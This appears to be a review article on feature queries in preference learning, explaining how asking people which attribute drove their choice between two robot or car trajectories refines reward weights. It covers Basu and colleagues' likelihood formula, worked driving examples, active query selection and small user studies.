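# Feature queries: asking people which attributes drove a preference

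## What a comparison of two behaviours leaves unsaid

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. It usually relies on comparisons, in which the system shows a person two options, such as two drives by a simulated car or two answers from a chatbot, and asks which is better. A feature query may ask which property of the options decided the choice, or how much each property matters in general. Robotics researchers, decision analysts, market researchers and language model developers all have versions of it.

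Comparisons became popular because the alternatives are hard for people. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, learned driving preferences from comparisons alone. They argued that many people cannot demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre, guide every joint of a robot arm, or say how much reward a movement deserves. Most people can watch two clips and pick one, but their pick carries very little information. Feature queries are meant to get more information from each comparison.

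### Weights, choices and beliefs

To learn from a choice, a system needs some account of what the person was weighing up. The common one in robotics is a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable property of a behaviour, and each feature has a reward weight, a number for how much it adds to or subtracts from the value the person sees:

$$R(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi)$$

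Here $\xi$ is one behaviour, such as a drive or an arm movement, $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $i$ summed over the behaviour, and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The four features are the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. The robot has to learn the weights.

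People do not choose with perfect consistency, so the next ingredient is a model of noisy choice. The probability that someone picks A over B rises with A's reward advantage:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably answers follow the true weights. At $\beta = 0$, the person chooses at random. At $\beta = 1$, an advantage of one unit gives a 73% chance of choosing A, and an advantage of three units gives 95%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes it as still the dominant way to learn from comparisons, including those that train language models. For more than two options, the model becomes the standard softmax formula, which *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal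 Experimental Design* (2025) uses to fit a generative model to one user's taste.

Under this model, comparisons cannot determine the absolute values of the scores or weights. Adding the same constant to every option's score changes no probability, as Pukdee and colleagues point out. Neither does doubling every weight while halving $\beta$, since the formula uses only their product. The learner can therefore find weights only relative to one another, and researchers usually cap their overall size to keep the problem well posed. People's choices also may not fit the formula. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores matches those preferences, and Pukdee and colleagues show that training then settles on the closest approximation the formula allows.

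Merker and colleagues also drop the assumption of a single $\beta$ and give each feature its own coefficient in each question. A coefficient of zero removes a feature from the sum, which represents a person who did not look at that feature when answering.

The last piece is the belief, a probability distribution over all the weightings the person might have. After each answer the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate weighting by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales so that the total is one:

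$$b'(w) \propto b(w)\,P(\text{answer} \mid w, \text{question})$$

This rule works with any kind of answer, not only a choice between two options, as long as we can specify how likely that answer is under each weighting.

### One choice between two cars

Suppose car A drives one unit faster than car B and one unit closer to other traffic. The two rides are equally smooth, so smoothness cancels, and A's advantage is the weight on speed minus the weight on distance from traffic. Suppose also that the learner starts with four possible passengers, all equally likely, and that $\beta$ is 1. The passenger picks A.

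| Possible passenger | Weight on speed | Weight on distance | Weight on smoothness | Chance of choosing A | Belief after "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 29.7% |
| In a hurry, hates jolts | 2 | 1 | 3 | 73% | 29.7% |
| Cares only about speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 29.7% |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 0 | 27% | 10.9% |

The answer makes the cautious passenger less likely but barely separates the other three, who want quite different cars. One of them would give up any amount of distance for speed, and another cares most about smoothness. The choice shows little more than that speed outweighs distance for this person, at these differences. It also slightly favours strong preferences. A passenger with weights of 4 and 1 would have chosen A 95% of the time, so the odds of that candidate relative to the hurried one rise by a factor of 1.3, which is weak evidence.

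As $\beta$ grows, the choice curve steepens, and in the limit each comparison becomes a single linear inequality on the weights, here "speed counts for at least as much as distance". Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat all feedback this way. The boundary of the inequality passes through the origin, so if all weightings start out equally likely, one comparison rules out half of them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) gives the same limit in terms of information, with one comparison yielding at most one bit, far less than a demonstration.

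With enough answers, comparisons can narrow down a reward's weights. When Larian and colleagues allowed five pieces of feedback of each type, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, because each one implies many inequalities at once. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, ahead of demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops, though feedback from a single environment still left some weightings that the learner could not tell apart. The case for feature queries is therefore mostly that people have limited patience for answering questions. Ten comparisons give a learner ten bits at best, and a driving reward may have seven weights.

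### Questions that ask for more

The table below lists five ways to follow up the choice between the cars, with the answers the passenger who is in a hurry and hates jolts would give.

| Question | Answer | What it shows about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature decided your choice? | Speed | On this pair, speed contributed more than any other feature |
| Which car is better on each feature? | A on speed, B on distance, no difference on smoothness | The direction in which each feature is good, and whether it counts at all |
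| How do the features rank? | Smoothness, speed, distance | The order of the weights |
| How would you divide 100 points among them? | 50, 33, 17 | The ratios between the weights |
| Why did you choose A? | "It got there sooner, and neither one jerked." | Which features come to mind, in the person's own words |

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) brought into reward learning the question of which feature decided a person's preference. For this pair, the answer adds almost nothing, because speed is A's only advantage and all of the passengers who remain likely would name it. If one car were both faster and smoother, the passenger who hates jolts would name smoothness and the other two would name speed, so the answer would distinguish passengers whom the comparison could not. The value of a feature query therefore depends heavily on which two behaviours the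 person has just seen.

Asking people which option they prefer on each feature shows whether they want more or less of it, which matters when the learner does not already know. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) put questions of this kind to people choosing mushrooms, where one person likes a zesty flavour and another avoids it. In the car example, such questions would identify the passenger who cares only about speed, because that passenger would have no preference about distance. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a similar question for a different purpose. People see two situations and say in which one a given feature is better respected. Their answers teach the system how the importance of that feature depends on the situation, before the system weighs it against other features.

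A ranking covers features that did not differ between the two behaviours, so it would have immediately identified the passenger who hates jolts. In theory, it also holds more information, because seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways. A ranking can therefore carry up to about 12 bits, compared with 2.8 for naming one feature. Assigning points to the features gives still more detail and would distinguish all four passengers. Analysts call the points given to a feature its stated importance.

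These ceilings assume that people can answer accurately, and more detailed questions are harder to answer. Rankings and points have a further problem. A weight means something only relative to a unit, and "how important is speed?" doesn't include one. One passenger may be thinking of a difference of five kilometres an hour and another of fifty. Questions about a choice just made avoid some of this problem, because people can see the differences on the screen.

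Free text is the least structured of the five question types and the hardest to turn into a probability. But a person explaining a choice may mention something the system does not measure, whereas every other question in the table takes the features as given. The features a person leaves out may also be informative. Peng and colleagues treat them as ones that did not matter.

### Where the questions came from

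Feature questions are older than reward learning. Search systems were letting users mark relevant words by 1990, and Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) applied the idea to training text classifiers in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*. Classifiers of that period learned a topic from whole documents, which a person labelled one at a time. Their system also showed the person ten words per round and asked which would help distinguish the topic from others. It then multiplied the counts of the marked words by ten, which made the classifier rely on them more.

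Labelling a word took 2.8 seconds on average, and labelling a document took 14.3. People were also fairly good at choosing informative words. The researchers computed the 20 most informative words from the full labelled collection and compared people's choices with that list. Of the words people marked, 58% were on the list, and these covered 65% of it. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents scored 35% and 38% on the same two measures. One participant missed "ct" in news about company earnings because they didn't know it stood for cents.

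With seven labelled documents, the feature answers raised a combined precision and recall score from 0.61 to 0.73 on earnings news, and from 0.04 to 0.60 on reports about Hurricane Mitch. Most of the useful words came up within ten rounds, and further questions about words added little. Raghavan and colleagues replayed judgements they had already collected instead of running live sessions, so the figures are weak evidence of how people cope with a mix of the two kinds of question.

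Robotics researchers took up the idea five years later. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, credit Raghavan and colleagues and describe a robot that has watched a person pour water into a cup. The robot can ask, "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" If the answer is no, it can try starting positions far above or below the ones it saw. If height does matter at the end, it keeps its later trials close to the demonstrated height. They also foresaw a problem that still exists, which is that some of a robot's variables, such as its hand's rotation about an external axis, mean nothing to an ordinary user. They suggested that the robot could move back and forth along that one variable to show what it was asking about.

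People seem to ask questions about features readily themselves. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 12 people learn four tabletop tasks from short videos and ask any questions they needed to. Participants asked about 41 questions each, and 82% were about features. Some asked whether a feature mattered, but more asked whether it had to be as shown in the video ("The circle on the top, it has to be green?"). The set-up probably inflated the share of feature questions, because participants could replay the videos and the experimenter refused to answer questions about a task's purpose. In a second experiment, people taught a robot that asked its own questions. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of them called the feature queries the smartest, though questions about whether the robot had performed correctly were the easiest to answer.

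Whether people's answers helped the robot depended on the features. For *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection* (2016), Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz asked crowd workers which measurements on a list, such as bounding-box volume and compactness, would help a robot tell bowls, cups, pitchers and plates apart. A classifier restricted to the workers' picks did worse on average than one that used every feature, and on a grocery-sorting task it only matched the automatic methods. When asked what else would help, the workers named texture, smell, hardness and the presence of a handle, most of which the robot could not measure.

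A second study, from 2018, gave a better result. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz had 30 people sort real groceries, with 84 candidate features. When the robot had few training examples, the features people chose worked better than those picked by statistical methods, and with more data the two performed about equally well. In follow-up tests in three other domains, people chose well only when they could recognise what the features meant. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova let a robot switch between asking for features, labels and demonstrations. The robot learned more efficiently with every strategy that mixed the three than it did by asking for labels or demonstrations alone.

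All of this work asked whether a feature was relevant, which is enough for sorting documents or groceries. A passenger who cares about both speed and distance would answer yes to each, but a reward must also specify the trade-off between them. In 2018 Basu and colleagues combined the two lines of research. They asked people which of two drives they preferred and then which feature was most responsible, and used both answers to update a single belief about the weights.

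## Learning reward weights from a named feature

To learn from a named feature, a system needs a way to calculate how likely a person with any given weights would be to name it. Basu and colleagues proposed a formula for this. Their feature question asked people to pick one from the list of features that made up the reward.

### How likely a person is to name each feature

The formula assumes that people try to name the feature that accounts for most of the difference in reward, and that they sometimes get it wrong. How much a feature accounts for depends on how much the person cares about it and how far the two drives differ on it:

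$$P(f \mid w, q) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_{\text{feat}}\, w_f\, |\phi_f(\xi_A) - \phi_f(\xi_B)|\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\left(\beta_{\text{feat}}\, w_i\, |\phi_i(\xi_A) - \phi_i(\xi_B)|\right)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, meaning the drives $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ and the traffic around them, and $f$ is the feature the person names. As before, $\phi_f(\xi_A)$ is the amount of that feature summed over drive A, and $w_f$ is its weight. The vertical bars give the size of the gap between the drives, regardless of which drive had more of the feature. The exponential turns each product of weight and gap into a positive score, and the denominator adds up the scores of all $k$ features so that the probabilities sum to one. $\beta_{\text{feat}}$ is a rationality coefficient for feature questions, separate from the one for comparisons. When it is large, people almost always name the feature with the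 largest product.

A person may name a feature other than the one they care about most. Suppose someone's weight on distance from traffic is 0.6 and on speed is 0.4, and the two cars differ by 0.5 units in distance and 1 unit in speed. The products are 0.3 for distance and 0.4 for speed, so speed is the likelier answer. From the answer "speed", the learner can conclude that the weight on speed is probably at least half the weight on distance. If $\beta_{\text{feat}}$ is very high, the answer gives one firm inequality of this kind for every other feature on the list. Basu and colleagues had seven driving features, so one feature answer could give six inequalities, whereas a comparison gives one.

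### A worked example

Suppose car A is 1 unit faster than car B and keeps 0.5 units farther from traffic, but its ride is 0.5 units less smooth. The difference A minus B in speed, distance and smoothness is (1, 0.5, −0.5). The learner starts by assuming the passenger is equally likely to care mostly about speed or mostly about distance. The rationality coefficient is 2 for comparisons and 4 for feature questions. The passenger picks A, then names speed.

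| | Mostly speed | Mostly distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on speed, distance, smoothness | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| A's advantage in reward | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Chance of choosing A | 83% | 71% |
| Chance of naming speed | 91% | 19% |
| Belief after "A" | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Belief after "A" and "speed" | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Both passengers would probably choose A, so the choice lifts the first candidate only from 0.50 to 0.54. They would give different reasons for it, though. For the first passenger, the products of weight and gap are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05. Multiplied by 4, they become 3.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the chance of naming speed is

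$$\frac{e^{3.2}}{e^{3.2} + e^{0.2} + e^{0.2}} \approx 0.91$$

For the second passenger, the products are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05, so distance is the most likely answer and speed has only a 19% chance. The answer "speed" therefore favours the first candidate by nearly five to one and raises the belief to 0.85. With comparisons alone, the passenger would have to choose A in eleven questions like this one to raise the belief that far.

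The size of the jump depends on $\beta_{\text{feat}}$. With a coefficient of 1, the same two answers would raise the first candidate only to 0.67. With an extremely high coefficient, the learner would rule out the second candidate. Basu and colleagues estimated the coefficient at 3.8 from a small pilot study and used a more cautious value of 2.5.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, later gave a general argument for that kind of caution. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under their true weights falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. A coefficient that is too low does less harm, because the learner just stays unsure for longer. They recommended estimating the coefficient separately for each kind of feedback, since some kinds are harder to give than others. To do this, they asked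 people to answer according to a reward function that the researchers already knew, and checked how often the answers fitted it. They tested this method on demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, but it would work for feature questions too.

### Why the two answers count separately

The update in the example multiplies the chance of the choice by the chance of the named feature:

$$P(c, f \mid w, q) = P(c \mid w, q)\; P(f \mid w, q)$$

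where $c$ is the option chosen. This treats the two answers as independent given the weights. They are still related, because the same weights produce both, but for a person whose weights we already know, hearing the choice would not change our guess about the feature.

Basu and colleagues called this a design choice, reasoning that people should be able to name the main feature correctly even if they get the comparison wrong. Suppose the passenger in the example picks B by mistake but still names speed. Picking B lowers the first candidate to 0.37, but naming speed raises it to 0.73, so the second answer is still useful despite the mistake in the first.

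They also mentioned an alternative, in which the feature answer depends on the choice and a feature is probable only if it favours the chosen option. After the passenger picks A, smoothness would drop out as a possible reason, because A is the less smooth car and both candidates like smoothness. This hardly matters when the choice and the named feature agree, since naming speed would take the first candidate to 0.83 instead of 0.85. After a choice of B, however, a strict version of the rule would leave smoothness as the only possible reason. The answer "speed" would then have zero probability under both candidates, which would rule them both out. A practical version would have to give inconsistent answers some probability.

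Multiplying the likelihoods of separate pieces of evidence is common practice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed it for any mixture of human feedback, with a coefficient for each type. Decision analysts also do this with signals that people do not give deliberately. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they took and how long they looked at each criterion. They multiplied the likelihood of the choice by the likelihoods of the response time and the viewing times, because each part is easier to specify alone and because modeling how the signals depend on one another would need far more answers than most people are willing to give. Both reasons apply equally well to feature questions.

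When the assumption fails, the learner becomes too confident. A passenger who mixes up the two cars will probably get both answers wrong. Someone may also choose on a vague impression and then look for a reason that fits the choice. That reason would mostly repeat what the choice already showed, so the learner would count the same evidence twice.

### Features that people dislike

A more serious problem is that the formula predicts people are less likely to name a feature they strongly dislike than one on which the two drives did not differ at all. The vertical bars remove the sign of the gap but not the sign of the weight, so a disliked feature, which has a negative weight, gets a negative product, while a feature with no gap gets zero.

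Elsewhere in the same paper, Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta_{\text{feat}}$ from the pilot data with a different version of the formula. It takes the absolute value of the whole product, so a strong dislike counts as much as a strong liking. The two versions give the same result when every weight is positive, as in the worked example, and different results otherwise.

For example, suppose the third feature is the number of jolts, and a passenger has weights of 0.2 on speed, 0.5 on distance from traffic and −0.8 on jolts. Car A is 0.5 units faster than B, 0.6 units closer to traffic and has 1 unit fewer jolts. A's advantage is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.6, so this passenger would probably choose A, mainly because of the jolts. The table shows the probability each version assigns to each answer, with a coefficient of 4 as before. The third version keeps the signs of both the weight and the gap,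 which is the chosen car's feature value minus the other car's.

| What the formula multiplies | Speed | Distance | Jolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by the size of the gap | 31% | 68% | 1% |
| Weight by gap, then drops the sign | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| Weight by gap, with both signs kept | 6% | 1% | 93% |

Under the first version, the most likely reason for choosing A is distance from traffic, even though A was the worse car on that feature. The first version also misleads the learner about who the passenger is. Suppose the learner starts out giving equal probability to this passenger and to one who likes jolts as much as this one dislikes them. The choice of A raises the probability of the real passenger to 87%. When the passenger then truthfully answers "jolts", the first version lowers that probability to 6%, because its formula makes this answer likely only from someone who enjoys jolts.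 The second version leaves it at 87%, since both passengers would be equally likely to name jolts, and the third raises it above 99%.

The passenger made no mistake. If the designer had recorded smoothness instead of jolts, the weight would be +0.8, and the first version would give this answer an 84% chance. Basu and colleagues also describe a feature in their own list whose value rises as the car gets closer to the edge of the road, so anyone who wants to stay on the road has a negative weight on it.

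There is a good theoretical case for keeping both signs. Jeon and colleagues treat every human response as a noisy choice among options, and the system translates each option into a behaviour whose reward it can compute. Switching a robot off, for example, translates into the robot stopping where it is. Similarly, naming "speed" could translate into an imagined drive that matches the rejected one except that it has the chosen car's speed. The imagined drive's reward exceeds the rejected drive's by the weight on speed times the signed gap, which is the product in the third version.

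*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) uses a signed rule of this kind to simulate people. A person watches one robot movement and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". The simulated person picks a feature based on its weight multiplied by the gap between the best possible movement and the one shown. If the movement has too much of a feature the person dislikes, the weight and the gap are both negative, so the product is positive. The answer includes a direction as well as the name of a feature.

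Designers can avoid the problem by defining every feature so that more is better, as Jiang and colleagues do. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for recommending investment portfolios that also allows no negative weights and builds the direction into each feature's definition. This works if everyone agrees on which direction is good. Where tastes differ, a system can hold two features, one for each direction, and Tiwari and colleagues' system can add the missing one during a conversation. Designers can also ask people which option is better on each feature, as Peng and colleagues did.

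### What the list of features has to get right

The formula also depends on the list that people choose from. People need to understand the features, as Basu and colleagues acknowledged. Theirs were mostly easy to explain, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, but a feature that a neural network learns from raw sensor data may have no name that a passenger would recognise. The formula also assumes that people weigh up everything on the list before they answer. Merker and colleagues use their separate coefficients to relax this assumption for comparisons.

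The probabilities in the formula sum to one over the listed features, so the model cannot represent a reason outside the list. A passenger who chose A because it avoided a flooded street would have to name something else, perhaps distance from traffic, and the learner would raise the weight on that feature.

Researchers have extended the list of features in several ways. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had people teach a robot arm the one feature it lacked, which took less data than learning the whole reward from scratch with a neural network. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, added a feature to a simulated car's reward by training a neural network on people's comparisons, and the reward then predicted their choices better. But a feature learned this way has no name, so the system cannot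 offer it as an answer to a feature question. In Tiwari and colleagues' system, a language model can propose a new feature when someone mentions a concern that matches nothing on the list. The system accepts the feature only if it can tie the feature to something measurable in the portfolios.

**Overlapping features.** A list can also divide one concern into several entries. Basu and colleagues had separate features for the distance to the centre of the lane and the distance to the edge of the road, and a passenger who likes a car to stay in its lane could reasonably name either. Suppose lane-keeping contributes 0.8 to a preference and speed contributes 0.4. With a coefficient of 4, the formula gives an 83% chance that the passenger names lane-keeping if it is a single entry. If the list splits it into two entries that contribute 0.4 each, the passenger's priorities stay the same, but all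 three answers become equally likely, and the chance that the passenger names one of the two lane-keeping entries falls to 67%.

**Units.** The choice of units affects what the learner infers unless its starting belief is adjusted to match. If the designer measures speed in units ten times as large, the speed gap becomes ten times smaller, and the weight on speed must be ten times larger to make up for it. In the worked example, the gap would shrink from 1 to 0.1. If the two candidates kept their weights, choosing A would now count slightly against the first one, and naming speed as well would raise the learner's belief in it only to 0.67, not 0.85, even though the cars and the answers were the same.

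Tiwari and colleagues put every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. They need to because their system also asks people directly which of two features matters more, and that question has no unit of its own. A weight then refers to a feature's whole range. That range depends on the options in the catalogue, so one extreme portfolio could change what "fees matter more than risk" means.

The question asks for one decisive feature even when two mattered. If speed and smoothness contributed equally, the model gives them equal chances of being named, and the person has to pick one more or less arbitrarily. Either answer still gives the learner some information, since both features probably contributed more than the others, but the learner cannot tell a near tie from a clear winner.

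In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of routes for a simulated off-road vehicle and ticked every reason that applied from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the preferred route and the reasons. It made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each reason, so raising the probability of one did not have to lower that of another. Adding the learned reward to the ordinary task reward raised the vehicle's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%, though this measures the combined effect of the preferences and the reasons.

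Basu and colleagues' formula connects each named feature to a particular weight, so an answer of "speed" changes the learner's estimate of the weight on speed. In Nayak and colleagues' network, the reasons shape the internal representation from which the network computes the reward, but nothing forces the reward to rise with smoothness when people tick "smoothness". Their method doesn't require specifying how weights lead to reasons, but it loses the direct link from a reason to a weight.

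## Choosing the trajectory pairs, and the gains measured in driving

When a person names a feature, what that tells the learner depends on the two drives the person has just watched. Basu and colleagues therefore needed a rule for choosing the drives as well as a formula for the answers. They prepared 7,000 pairs in advance, and after each answer the learner searched them for the most useful pair to show next, a method called active learning.

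### Scoring a pair before anyone sees it

The score came from Sadigh and colleagues, who had used it for plain comparisons. An answer to a rich query is a combination of a choice and a named feature, so seven features give 2 × 7 = 14 possible answers. When an answer $a$ arrives, the learner updates its belief as before. Until it rescales them, the probabilities of all the weightings add up to less than one:

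$$\bar p(a) = \sum_w b(w)\,P(a \mid w, q)$$

This total is also the probability that the learner gave to answer $a$ before asking. The shortfall, $1 - \bar p(a)$, is the volume that the answer removes. The learner cannot know which answer will come, so it averages the shortfall over all 14, weighting each by its probability:

$$V(q) = \sum_a \bar p(a)\,\bigl(1 - \bar p(a)\bigr) = 1 - \sum_a \bar p(a)^2$$

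The learner then shows the pair with the highest score. Surprising answers remove more volume than expected ones, so a pair scores well when the learner cannot predict the answer.

An answer can be unpredictable because the possible passengers disagree with one another, which is what the learner needs, or because each of them is guessing. The score does not distinguish between these cases. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that showing someone the same drive twice achieves the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing. Their proof concerns choices between behaviours, but it carries over to rich queries. With two identical drives, the formula for naming a feature makes all seven features equally likely, so all 14 answers are equally likely and $V$ reaches its maximum of 13/14.

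Pairs that are merely similar have the same problem. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes a car whose belief about the passenger's preferred merging speed is spread evenly from 20 to 30 mph. A question that cuts this range in half would offer merges at 24.9 and 25.1 mph, which no passenger could tell apart.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed using information gain instead, which Basu and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative:

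$$I(q) = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(a \mid w, q)\bigr]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The formula takes the learner's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible weightings. Two identical drives now score zero. The computation takes no longer than for volume removal.

The two candidate passengers from the earlier worked example, one who mostly wants speed and one who mostly wants distance, show how much the scores can differ. The starting belief and coefficients are the same as in that example. With only two candidates, a question can yield at most one bit of information.

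| Pair of drives | Comparison: volume removed | Comparison: information gain | Rich query: volume removed | Rich query: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.83 | 0 bits |
| A is 1 unit faster, 0.5 farther from traffic, 0.5 less smooth | 0.35 | 0.02 bits | 0.71 | 0.44 bits |
| A is 1 unit faster, 1 unit closer to traffic | 0.50 | 0.28 bits | 0.70 | 0.73 bits |

For rich queries, volume removal ranks the three pairs in the opposite order to information gain. The table also shows that on the middle pair, the one from the worked example, nearly all the information comes from the named feature.

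Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on plain comparisons in four simulated tasks, one of them driving, with 100 random weightings. Questions chosen by information gain revealed the weights faster in all four tasks, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially on early questions. In a study with real people, 15 answered questions about simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a robot arm. Participants first ranked the features in plain language to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in a random order. Participants found the information gain questions easier in every task and preferred the driving and tossing behaviour that resulted.

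Volume removal can still work in practice. Bıyık and colleagues noted that a computer search for the best pair often settles on a good but imperfect one and never finds the useless optimum. Basu and colleagues' fixed pool of pairs provided a different safeguard. They selected 19 plausible reward functions, discarding any that rewarded crashing, and computed the best drive for each in 40 traffic situations. The two drives in a pair therefore came from different reward functions, although two functions might produce much the same drive on an empty road.

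Information gain has since become common. Merker and colleagues use it, as does *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). *Improving through Interaction* (2026) works out which pairs have the highest information gain when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The two behaviours should have equal value under the learner's current best guess, and their features should differ as much as possible. For example, one drive could be much faster than the other but pass much closer to other cars, if the learner thinks these differences cancel out.

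### Simulated passengers

Basu and colleagues first tested rich queries on simulated people. They picked 20 sets of true weights, simulated answers to up to 40 questions with each set, and compared learning from rich queries with learning from comparisons alone. The seven features described the car's position in its lane, distance from the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and avoidance of reversing.

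They measured success in four ways:

- the probability that the learner gave to the true weights;
- the total probability of all weightings close to the true ones;
- how closely the learner's single best guess matched the true weights;
- regret, the true reward that a car would lose in new situations by driving according to the learned weights.

When the simulated people never made mistakes and the learner assumed they never would, rich queries did significantly better on all four measures. The F statistic, which compares an effect with the leftover variation, was 374 for the probability of the true weights but only 4.9 for the match between the best guess and the truth. A learner that saw only comparisons could therefore reach a reasonable guess, but with much less confidence. Regret, which matters most to a passenger, had an F statistic of 10.

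The researchers then added realistic mistakes to the answers, using rationality coefficients based on a pilot study with a few real people, and ran each combination of weights and question type 100 times. Rich queries again did best on all four measures. With that many runs, though, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

In the pilot, people answered comparisons more consistently when a feature question followed, so the simulated people in the two conditions had different coefficients for comparisons, roughly 5 and 2. It is also unclear which condition had which value, because the pilot implies that the rich queries had the higher one, but one plot's caption assigns it to comparisons alone. If the pilot's order is right, some of the advantage in this simulation comes from assuming that people would make fewer mistakes.

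**Wrong assumptions about the person.** In a third test, the learner always assumed a coefficient of 2.5 for feature answers, while the true value ranged from zero (random answers) to infinity (perfect answers). Comparisons were always answered perfectly. As the true value rose, performance went from about the level of comparisons alone to about the level of perfect feature answers. Random feature answers did little harm because the cautious coefficient kept the learner from trusting them much. The test covers only random mistakes. If someone always named speed when smoothness was the real reason, the errors would not average out.

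A more basic weakness of all the simulations is that the computer generated its answers from the same formula the learner used to interpret them, and only the amount of noise sometimes differed. The simulations therefore show how much information a feature answer holds if people behave as the formula assumes, but not whether people do.

### When people can skip the feature question

Basu and colleagues also let the simulated people answer "I don't know" to the feature question, in which case the learner used only their choice between the drives. A simulated person gave this answer whenever no feature stood out, meaning that the probability of naming each of the seven features was within 0.066 of one in seven, or between about 8% and 21%.

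They tried this in two ways. In one, the learner chose its questions as if people would always answer. In the other, it predicted when they would skip and took this into account when scoring each pair. The results after 40 questions, for one set of true weights and averaged over 100 runs, were:

| | Probability of the true weights | Total probability of close weights |
|---|---|---|
| Must name a feature | 0.012 | 0.6 |
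| May skip, and the learner doesn't plan for it | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| May skip, and the learner plans for it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The paper gives the 0.8 as 0.9 in another passage, but skipping the planning for the feature question helped either way. Planning for it made the learner about as slow as one that asked no feature questions. This surprised the researchers, because a better model of the person should help. They suspected that the planning interacted badly with volume removal.

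This could follow from the formula. Volume removal favours pairs on which all the features are about equally likely to be named, and these are the pairs that people skip. If the learner expects a skip, only two answers remain, so the score cannot exceed 0.5. The highest scores then go to pairs that people come close to skipping, where they name a feature but are almost guessing.

Planning for an opt-out can help. Bıyık and colleagues added an "about equal" option to plain comparisons and included it in their model of how people choose. This improved volume removal, because a pair of identical drives now had a predictable answer and no longer received the top score. Choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning, with or without the option.

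### Ten students in a driving simulator

For the test with real people, Basu and colleagues recruited ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 20 comparisons and 20 rich queries and could skip when unsure. The system learned one set of weights from each type of query, then planned two drives, one for each set of weights, in each of ten test situations. The students chose the drive they preferred and rated both.

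Participants chose the drive learned from rich queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on all four statements, including "I would like to ride in the car using trajectory X". On a seven-point scale, they gave the feature questions an average of 5.8 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the drives.

This is the most direct evidence that feature questions improve what a robot learns about driving. It is encouraging because people answered according to their own tastes instead of a formula, and judged the resulting behaviour rather than the weights. But ten students is a very small sample. Each judged ten situations, giving 100 choices in total, but all of a student's choices compared the same two learned rewards, so they are far from independent. The result could be near 74% just because the rich queries happened to work well for seven or eight students.

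The test was also uneven because the researchers matched the number of queries, but 20 rich queries require 40 answers and 20 comparisons require only 20. They did not report how long people took on each type. A fairer test would allow the same amount of time for each method. In a later study with a different kind of feature question, Peng and colleagues found no significant increase in effort, which makes a large difference in time less likely.

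A feature query can be worth asking even if it counts as a separate question. On the last pair in the table of scores, the feature answer adds 0.45 bits, compared with 0.28 for the choice itself. This assumes that feature answers are as reliable as the coefficient of 4 implies. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based for example on the time a person needs to answer, and prove that the learner should stop once the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. The learner could use the same calculation to decide, for each pair, whether to follow the comparison with a feature question.

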